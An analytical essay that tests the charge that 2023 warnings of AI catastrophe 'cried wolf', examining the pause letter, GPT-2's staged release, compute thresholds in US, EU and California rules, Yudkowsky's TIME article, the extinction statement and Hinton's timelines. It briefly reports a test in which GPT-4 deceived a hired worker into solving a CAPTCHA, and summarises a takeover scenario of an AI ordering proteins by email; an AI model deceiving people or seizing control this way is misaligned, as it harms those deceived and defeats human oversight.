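# The charge that 2023 warnings of imminent AI danger cried wolf

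## What the crying-wolf charge says and how to test a warning

The crying-wolf charge is that AI safety advocates raised false alarms and so deserve less belief now. These advocates, whom critics often call "doomers", argue publicly for measures against severe harm from advanced AI. In 2023, researchers, company heads and government advisers warned that AI models not much stronger than those of the day could be dangerous. Companies then released several stronger generations, and no catastrophe followed.

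Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, stated the charge in December 2024 while moderating a panel at the newspaper's annual business conference, published as DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024). He said that safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, and that people were starting to discount their predictions because AI "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Some of the people he was describing were on the panel, including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

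Roose's sentence contains two claims. The first is that the models came out and the world carried on, and the second is that the audience has stopped listening. A count of releases and disasters is evidence about the first claim. Only polls and political behaviour can settle the second, because people sometimes lose faith in a forecaster who was right.

### Panics in general and warnings in particular

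The charge comes in two forms. The broader one is that every new technology meets with panic, and AI is only the latest. Sarah Guo, a venture investor on the same panel, argued that people once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. James Lewis, then a senior vice president at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, made the case at more length in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. Lewis listed the mass famine that writers expected in the 1960s, the claim in the early 1970s that the earth could not support 4 billion people, and peak oil. None of these predictions came true, and Lewis saw no reason to think the AI warnings would be more accurate.

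The argument from past panics is weaker than it sounds. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared the electric wires overhead, which did kill people. Those were fears of local damage. Lewis's examples are more relevant, but Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, accepting that they posed a real threat to humanity's existence. So the list contains one true alarm, and a reader can't use the argument to identify such an alarm in advance.

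Lewis also counts as a false alarm a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis puts the Covid-19 death toll at 7 million over three years. But the pandemic did come, almost immediately, so the pundit was right about the event and overestimated its size. A tally that records only whether a prediction came true can't show that a warning was partly right.

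The narrower charge is that specific warnings about specific AI models failed. Those warnings are in dated texts, which readers can compare with the record of what happened.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Public warnings soon followed. An open letter in March asked AI laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google and warned, in TechSpot's summary, that AI systems were becoming more dangerous as companies exploited their growing power. The same month hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that listed AI among the risks of human extinction. In June *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported a survey in which close to half of the chief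 executives feared that outcome within five to ten years. A British government adviser and the head of Anthropic each gave a timeframe, in years, for a more specific danger.

Sceptics disputed the warnings from the start. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and led AI research at Meta at the time, called the supposed threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". Later releases, including GPT-5, gave sceptics a track record to point to.

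These are the main frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) over the period in which that record built up:

| Release | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | Google DeepMind |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Anthropic |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, free for anyone to download | Meta |
| September 2024 | o1, the first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in steps before it answers | OpenAI |
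| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable reasoning model | DeepSeek |
| February 2025 | Grok 3; Claude 3.7; GPT-4.5 | xAI; Anthropic; OpenAI |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Anthropic |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |

The release of GPT‑5, in the last row, became a milestone in the argument. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented the model as a significant leap over the company's earlier models, and within days David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, declared that the doomers had been wrong.

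Several warnings depend on the term "generation", though, which is imprecise. The research group Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5 six months earlier, because it had shifted effort to post-training, the training that follows after a model has learned to predict text. That comparison covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more computation if experiments are included. A warning about "the next generation" and a warning about models above some amount of training computation may therefore need to be tested at different times, even if they concern the same danger.

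### Two meanings of "crying wolf"

In the fable, the shepherd boy lies. He shouts that there is a wolf for fun, and the villagers learn that his shouts aren't evidence of one. In current English, "crying wolf" can also mean sincerely warning of a danger that doesn't occur.

A critic who accuses someone of lying needs evidence of what that person believed at the time, or at least of what they stood to gain, while a critic who says a sincere alarm came to nothing only needs to know what happened. The penalties should differ too. A known liar's next warning is worthless, but someone who honestly warns of one-in-ten dangers should expect nine in ten such warnings to come to nothing, and may still be right to give every one if the danger is bad enough.

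Roose's remark fits the second meaning. Others mean something closer to the first. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI companies, accuses some of the same people of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release" for seven years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He was writing about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Marcus wrote that the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale two months later, and that its valuation rose sharply in between.

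Companies do have a motive to exaggerate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, observed in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely lose money "by predicting calamity". But a motive to exaggerate does not show that a given alarm was false, and the release is poor evidence of bluffing. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic planned in April to develop safeguards on a less risky model first and then make Mythos-class models widely available, so a later release with guardrails is roughly what the company had announced. Marcus's argument also applies only to companies with something to sell. Many of the people who gave warnings in 2023 were academics or worked for charities, and accusing them of hype requires separate evidence.

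### GPT-2, the stock precedent

Marcus's seven years begin in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to publish it in full. Critics usually bring up this episode first. Scientific American and The Decoder both cited it when Anthropic held back Mythos. The usual summary is that OpenAI called GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", then released it nine months later, and nothing happened.

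Those words do not appear in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that started it. The company wrote that it was withholding the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications", which it listed as misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. The post does not mention extinction or losing control of the model, which wrote passable paragraphs but sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other groups could reproduce the work. It wanted to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

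OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, publishing larger and larger versions over the year. The first was 8 percent of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review, and the complete model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), came out in November. Outside partners ran tests along the way. In the findings that OpenAI published with the full model, people surveyed by a Cornell University team gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI had nevertheless seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

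Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 post before helping to found Anthropic, reviewed it five years later in *Import AI 375* (2024). Clark concluded that everything on the post's list had come true, but mostly with much better models that arrived much later, and with milder effects than the team had expected. Clark said the list had missed the most disruptive use of language models so far, which was producing low-grade text to make money. More generally, Clark thought that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when a harm will come, at what scale, and how severe it will be. Clark also regretted that the team had little evidence for some of the items. It had studied whether readers found synthetic news credible, but had run no experiments on impersonation.

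This admission is more damaging than the popular version of the story, and fairer. The 2019 post gives no date, so nobody can say that a deadline passed. But one of its authors has since said that the team thought the harms were imminent, and they were not. The episode is a limited precedent for the warnings of 2023. AI developers misjudged the timing of spam and fake news, which is some reason to doubt their timing on other things, but this is not an example of a failed prediction of doom, because nobody at OpenAI made one.

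### Four questions for any warning

Much of the quarrel over GPT-2 comes from people grading different things. Four questions keep them apart.

1. What would count as fulfilment? Some warnings concern a capability, something a model will be able to do. Others concern a harm, damage that actually occurs. A year without damage does not refute a warning about capability, and a laboratory demonstration does not fulfil a warning about damage.

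2. By when? A dated warning can fail on a known day. An undated one cannot, and phrases such as "soon" or "the next generation" fall in between. If the thing arrives late, the warning was a false alarm for the stated period, though its author made a smaller mistake than someone whose danger never arrives at all.

3. How likely did the author say it was? "Will", "could" and "a ten percent chance" are different statements, and newspapers tend to turn the last two into the first. Hedges of this kind protect the author only if they were in the original wording.

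4. On what condition? Many warnings hold only if something is done or left undone, typically "unless developers add safeguards". If developers did add them, the bad outcome was never due. Defenders of the huge repair effort before the year 2000, when programmers feared that computers would misread the date, explain the quiet New Year that followed in the same way.

A determined defender could use these questions to excuse any warning by saying that it was only about capability, that it described only a possibility, or that somebody must have prevented the harm. To prevent this, the answers must come from what the author said at the time, and a warning too vague to be proved wrong should earn its author no credit.

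In an invented example, a researcher writes in June 2023, "Unless developers block requests for hacking help, there is a one-in-four chance that by the end of 2025 a public AI model will be able to guide an untrained person through breaking into a hospital's computer network."

This warning is fulfilled if a model has the capability it describes. To check, testers could recruit people with no hacking experience, give half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and ask both groups to attack a replica of a hospital network. The difference in success between the groups is the uplift, or how much the model adds to the tools people already had. The researcher did not predict an actual attack, so a critic can't refute the warning by observing in January 2026 that no chatbot has shut down a hospital, and a supporter can't confirm it just by pointing to a real attack on one.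 Criminals were breaking into hospital networks long before ChatGPT, so the supporter would have to show what the model contributed.

The forecast has a clear deadline of 31 December 2025. If a model first passes the test in April 2026, the researcher raised a false alarm and was four months out. If models still fail it in 2035, the researcher misunderstood the technology. Either way, the stated odds were three to one against a pass by the deadline, so a single miss was the expected result and should do little harm to the researcher's credibility, though a long run of such misses would damage it badly.

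The condition is the hardest part to check. If every company trained its public models to refuse requests of this kind, a test in which the models refuse does not show what they could have done. Testers would need a version with the refusals switched off, or a downloadable model from which anyone can remove them. If nobody ran that test, there is no basis for the critic to count the warning as a failure or for the researcher to claim that the safeguards averted a disaster.

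Suppose the researcher had written only that AI "may soon put hospitals at risk". That warning has no capability to test, no date, no probability and no condition. Readers in 2026 could call it prophetic or hysterical, and nothing in the record would show who was wrong.

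## The March 2023 pause letter and the limits set just above GPT-4

The best-known warning of 2023 was a letter whose signatories wanted AI companies to stop training stronger models for six months. The six months was the length of the proposed pause, not a prediction of when a disaster would happen. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Critics have since read it as a forecast that the next model would be dangerous, but whether it was one depends on the wording.

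### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and governments were to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. Other AI research could continue. The letter also listed slower work for governments, such as setting up regulators, tracking large computing clusters and making developers liable for harm.

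The letter presents the dangers as questions about whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, or risk "loss of control of our civilization". A person can answer no to all of these without predicting that any will happen. The letter gives no date or probability for a catastrophe and does not tie one to the next model. Its strongest claim about the present is that the laboratories were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and the signatories replied that this point had come.

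The letter had more than 1,100 signatories when it became news on 29 March (Fortune, 2023) and 27,565 by 5 May. Signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. Three research scientists at DeepMind also signed, as did Gary Marcus, who later accused AI companies of scaring people for profit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

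The signatories did not share one fear, and the list of names doesn't establish a common prediction. The letter cites two works in support of the phrase "profound risks": Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors worry about bias and misinformation and are dismissive of talk of superintelligence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, and the remaining signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. Some of the people listed never signed, because pranksters had added false names after the text leaked.

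The institute was open about its doubts. Its staff assumed that AGI, meaning AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can, was possible and would come sooner than many expected, but added in the same answers, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Akhil (2023) wrote in that month's *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* that nobody could know with certainty how close AGI was. These hedges date from the week of the letter's release, so they are not excuses made up later. But they appeared in the supporting documents, which far fewer people read than the letter.

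### What happened in the six months and after

No company paused. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reported within days that Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, would not agree to a pause. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the institute that organised the letter, said in September 2023, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*). He said the main goal had been to let people voice their anxiety without looking like scaremongers. Bengio had said at the launch that six months would not be enough, but "we have to raise the flag" (Mila, 2023, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*).

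Asking for more than you expect to get is ordinary politics, but it gives critics some grounds for complaint, because readers who took "immediately" at face value believed in an emergency stop that the organiser never thought would happen. That does not make the alarm insincere, though. In the same interview, Tegmark said it was quite likely that AGI was very close, and cited a forecast of 2026 from Metaculus, a prediction website. Tegmark professed not to know the date, but described a shift among company leaders and researchers towards timelines of one or two years. AGI had not arrived by September 2025, two years after the interview. A critic can fairly hold that against anyone who gave the estimate, but the letter, which 27,565 people signed, did not include it.

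If everyone had complied, the minimum pause would have ended in late September 2023. The public saw no model clearly stronger than GPT-4 for another year. Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 roughly matched it and led on some tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, scores rose only from 86.4 percent for GPT-4 to 88.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 90.2 for GPT-4.1, a 2025 one, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Those small gains understate the progress, because errors in the questions keep legitimate scores below about 93 percent. An index that combines many tests gives a better picture. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that the leading models' scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. The first reasoning model, o1, came out in September 2024, eighteen months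 after GPT-4.

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to that step. Writing in Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* after the release of GPT-5, the essayist Rohit Krishnan cites the lack of ill effects over the previous year as one reason the mood had turned from doom to realism. He is right about catastrophes, but Tegmark had also predicted "a lot of lesser disasters" before any that threatened extinction. That prediction is harder to check because weaker systems were already causing harm.

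The institute's own examples were a drug-discovery model that researchers had turned to designing chemical weapons in 2022, a test in which GPT-4 tricked a hired worker into solving a "prove you are human" puzzle, and a person who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. All three involved GPT-4 or something less capable, so a ban on training anything stronger would have prevented none of them. Nor are they evidence about what a stronger model would do. The institute seems to have set the limit at GPT-4 because it was the most capable model anyone had built.

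### Whether a precaution is a forecast

Defenders of the letter say that its signatories asked for caution and predicted nothing. That is almost right, but a request for caution does commit people to a minimum estimate of the risk. Let *p* be the probability that the next models cause a catastrophe if nobody pauses, *L* the loss if they do, *r* the share of the risk that a pause would remove, and *C* the cost of pausing. The pause is worth having when

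*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The pause is then worth its cost if *p*, the risk without a pause, exceeds 10 billion / (0.5 × 10 trillion), or one in 500. Someone who puts the risk at one in 400 should therefore want the pause, even while fully expecting the next model to do no harm.

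The critics' best reply is that the letter's tone suggests its signatories put the danger well above a one-in-400 chance. They wrote of an "out-of-control race", demanded an immediate stop and wanted governments to step in if companies refused. People reserve that tone for dangers they think fairly likely and fairly near. If the signatories had believed that several more generations would be harmless, they could also have asked for a halt later, when it would have had fewer drawbacks and better evidence behind it. By asking for it at GPT-4, they implied that something not far above GPT-4 might be dangerous, but the models just above GPT-4 were not dangerous.

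Another problem with an argument that needs only a small probability is that it always applies. It would have supported the same letter after GPT-3, and it would support one after every model since. The letter does name a condition for going ahead, that systems be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but it describes no test by which a developer could meet that standard.

Defenders of the letter's timing argue that rules take much longer to write than models take to train. The institute conceded at the time that the work it wanted would take more than six months. Tegmark compared the companies to drivers heading for a cliff in thick fog. If nobody can see the edge, drivers should brake well short of it, and a driver who does so isn't claiming that the edge is ten metres away. On this view, the signatories chose GPT-4 as the limit because the companies were about to go beyond it without any rules,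 and a later halt would have left even less time to write them.

The institute also cited a precedent for the pause. In the 1970s biologists stopped certain recombinant DNA experiments, which splice genes from one organism into another, because they could not rule out creating a dangerous microbe. They met at Asilomar in California in 1975, agreed on safety rules and resumed work. The feared epidemics never came, and hardly anyone says the biologists cried wolf. But the comparison is slightly too favorable to the AI letter, because the biologists stopped their own experiments, whereas most of the people who signed in 2023 were asking someone else to stop.

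The letter's defenders are right that it does not belong on a list of failed predictions, because its signatories did not say that the next model, or any particular model, would cause a disaster. Its demand for a pause looks premature, since the first clear step beyond GPT-4 took eighteen months and did no visible large-scale damage. A defender can reply that those eighteen months were the time to prepare, and that governments made only modest use of them. But the letter is too vague to earn its signatories credit if a model does one day cause a catastrophe.

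### Turning "more powerful than GPT-4" into a number

A law needs something an official can measure, and the institute suggested the total computation used to train a model. Its staff wrote that most researchers agreed this was a good proxy for the model's power, so a pause could apply to any training run above some threshold. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication.

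A short formula gives a good estimate. Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust its parameters afterwards. So

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta made free to download in July 2023, the calculation is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The table shows the same calculation for a few other models whose developers published the figures. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only those.

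| Model | Year | Parameters in use | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

OpenAI has not published figures for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate is about 2 × 10^25.

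The lowest of the thresholds that drew accusations of crying wolf came from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. In September 2023 it proposed that the European Union sort general-purpose models into tiers and place most duties on the top tier, called Type II. The full proposal puts models of between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP in that tier and describes them as a potential existential risk if seriously misaligned (pursuing aims their makers did not intend). Developers would have had to undergo outside audits and halt or withdraw any model they could not show to be trustworthy.

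Llama 2 was already at eight times the bottom of that range when the proposal came out, and GPT-3 had passed it three years earlier. In its summary, *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), The Future Society counted about ten companies in its top tier, called computation a stand-in for how general a model's abilities are, and expected to update the measure over time. Still, the proposal applied the words "existential risk" to products that people were using without incident. It is the closest thing among these rules to a false alarm, and it falls short of a forecast only because it was conditional.

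The proposal would also have restricted open models, which anyone can download. A company cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have copies, so requiring it to be able to do so amounts to banning open release. Ben's Bites (2024) reposted an argument from that January that many safety organisations had backed bans that would have criminalised releasing open models that already existed, even as the organisations' defenders insisted that the concern was only with a handful of future models. By the arithmetic above, that complaint applies to The Future Society's limit.

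### The American and European lines

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold and required less of developers. Those who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order did not forbid them to train or release such models.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. A model above it is classed as having "systemic risk", unless its developer can persuade the regulator otherwise, and carries extra duties such as testing and incident reporting. Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) noted in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* that this class overlaps with the American one. The Centre for Future Generations, a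 European think tank, called the threshold the most ambitious compute threshold to date and the best mechanism available, but warned that the duties for the largest models could be out of date before they took effect.

President Trump revoked the American order on 20 January 2025. Four weeks later xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took several times 10^26 FLOP to train. The European duties began to apply that August. SB 53, a California law on frontier models, uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the revoked order.

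Krishnan treats these thresholds as failed warnings. He writes that models, including downloadable ones, have passed "the supposed threshold of danger" of 10^26, and that no great hack followed when Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, released models above 10^25. He is wrong about some of these models. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest downloadable models of the time, used less than half of 10^26, and DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of 10^25. But he is right that closed models such as Grok 3 passed 10^26 and that no catastrophe followed.

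The reporting line marked the point above which a government wanted to examine models, not the point at which they became dangerous. Such a line has to sit below the level where the government expects trouble, or the reports will come too late. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and that rule has not failed just because most of those deposits are honest. The critics have a stronger case against proposals that would have banned or withdrawn models at a given size, since a ban needs more justification than a reporting rule.

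### Strong models below the line

Some advocates chose very low limits because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If that efficiency doubled every year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would need 10^25 a little over three years later and 10^23 after ten. A fixed limit low enough to cover that model after ten years would also cover harmless models at the start. Critics can then cite those harmless models as evidence that the people who set the limit were alarmists.

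By the end of 2026 the opposite error had appeared, since a rule triggered only by training compute above 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of that year's Claude models, which were far stronger than GPT-4. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published data on the company's training runs that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the main disclosure, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records.

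According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported the Californian law, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving than it otherwise might, though only Anthropic can check whether its training is more efficient.

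*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that depends on monitoring computation, because dangerous models might soon need less computation than monitors were looking for. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that Anthropic's strongest models had probably used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest models but misses those just below them.

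Size has also become a worse guide to ability. Radar Digital reports that, in Anthropic's data, three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. Later training made the difference. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Comparisons between the two companies are rough because they measure on different data. Still, the institute's staff could write "larger than GPT-4" and "more powerful than GPT-4" in 2023 as if they meant the same thing, and a legislator who did that now would be mistaken.

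The institute's leaders continued to support numerical limits. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, went well beyond a six-month pause and argued for closing the gates to AGI and superintelligence altogether, partly through hard caps on computation.

People inside the AI companies took up a version of the pause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on slowing frontier development. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining results and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but thought pretraining results were too narrow a basis. Anthropic would rather tie limits to what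 finished models can do in tests. Under Pachocki's plan, each company would stop at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. The 2023 letter had no such milestone. It called for a pause of at least six months and set a standard of proof that nobody had said how to meet.

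## Extinction warnings that named no near date

Critics who say that AI safety advocates cried wolf usually mean warnings of extinction. Three that they often cite from the spring of 2023 are an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky in TIME magazine, a one-sentence public statement, and an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton of how soon AI would be smarter than people. Only Hinton's gives a range of years, which begins in 2028. Critics therefore cannot point to a missed deadline, but they do object that a warning without a deadline can never be proved wrong.

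### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for over twenty years. His article appeared on 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter became news. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The danger starts when AI becomes smarter than people, and nobody can tell in advance exactly when that will be.
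2. Training produces huge arrays of numbers that nobody can interpret. Developers therefore don't know how to make a system care about people, or how to check whether it does.
3. A very capable system that doesn't care about people will use everything within reach for its own purposes, including the atoms in their bodies.
4. People would lose the fight, as a ten-year-old loses at chess to the program Stockfish. The system could start with nothing but an internet connection, by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order.
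5. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive this one, so the first serious attempt has to succeed.
6. Learning to do this safely could easily take thirty years, and the abilities of AI are improving much faster than anyone's understanding of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky concluded that if anyone builds "a superhumanly smart AI" in anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone dies. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres.

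The prediction is about superhuman AI, so GPT-5's harmless release counts against it only if GPT-5 was superhuman. Few critics believe it was, and most cite GPT-5 because they found it disappointing.

Yudkowsky mentioned GPT-5 in only one passage of the article, where he worried that companies might create conscious minds and own them. He wrote that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, people could no longer justifiably say "probably not self-aware" and would have to admit that nobody knew. He added that developers who know so little about what they are making are doing something dangerous and should stop, but he did not predict that GPT-5 would kill anyone.

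Still, the condition protects Yudkowsky less than his defenders suggest. In a note added two days later, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt his plan: "I expect that we all die." Because he expected the condition to be met, he was predicting extinction. He also implied a rough time limit. He described a parent's grief at seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not live to grow up, and he wanted policymakers to realise that their own children would die too. TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a later profile, reports that MIRI did not match its employees' retirement savings because it thought AI would change the future too much for ordinary retirement planning to make sense. The implied limit is therefore a few decades, so the release of GPT-5 is little evidence of whether he will turn out to be right.

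Other people often drop the condition when they retell the argument. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put it in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) describes the book, together with the scenario *AI 2027*, as claiming that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade.

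### The one-sentence statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories agreed to nothing beyond that. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that even the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself.

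Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. So did Bill Gates, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and several professors at Chinese universities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader of Meta had signed. The centre confirmed each name by email or in person, so it avoided the fake signatures that had embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter.

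The statement contains no date or probability and mentions no model. The press release attributes the risk to "advanced, future AI systems" and quotes Hendrycks as saying it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place, which is not how people talk about a danger they expect next year.

The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against that. Few people conclude from the absence of nuclear war since 1945 that governments were wrong to try to prevent it. A stronger objection would be that the risk is negligible, or that nothing anyone does now will reduce it.

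To get such broad agreement, the statement committed its signatories to very little. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand could sign next to someone who put it at one in two. Individuals were sometimes more specific. Bove (2023) reported that same month, in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, that Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety research at OpenAI, gave a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI would take over and that many or most people would die. That estimate didn't specify a year either.

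### When Hinton's estimate falls due

Hinton had thought for years that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he told an interviewer, "Now I think it's more likely to be five to 20." Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* called this a tentative prediction. Counting from that month, the range is May 2028 to May 2043, which had not yet begun in December 2026.

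He gave interviewers slightly different estimates, none of which committed him to a date that has passed, though a critic could make him sound more alarmed by choosing among them. In a public radio broadcast carried by KUAC (2023), he said that such AI was "maybe only five years away", while he told Lazarus of The Spectator "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". In an interview that Technology Times reprinted, he repeated the range of five to 20 years but would not rule out "a year or two", or a hundred years. Earlier in 2023, however, he had told CBS that it was "not going to happen in the next year or two", according to Futurism.

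The range is also a forecast of capability, so Hinton's estimate would still be correct if AI became smarter than people in 2035 and did no harm. He gave separate odds for disaster and expressed little confidence in them. He told Lazarus that when you understand very little about two possible outcomes, you should put each at 50 percent. He later estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent, and PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* quotes him calling that "just a wild guess".

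Analytics India Magazine reported that Hinton, in a 2024 lecture, put the probability that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years at 0.5. That is a weaker claim than his 2023 one. If no such AI exists by 2044, that won't by itself show the forecast was bad, because half of all events forecast at even odds should fail to happen.

A better reason to doubt Hinton's timing is his 2016 prediction that AI would largely replace radiologists within five years. He has since admitted that he was wrong by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. The same error here would turn five to 20 years into 15 to 60, or 2038 to 2083. One failed forecast about hospital jobs doesn't establish a correction factor, but it is relevant because it was also a dated prediction by Hinton about AI.

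### A search for failed predictions

In January 2025 a writer sympathetic to the advocates published a forum essay about the crying-wolf charge. The writer had often seen the accusation but had never seen anyone support it with a specific prediction that turned out false. The essay examines five examples of the charge, including a Forbes column and a podcast remark by Kevin Roose, and none of the five accusers cited such a prediction. The writer had also asked for examples on Twitter.

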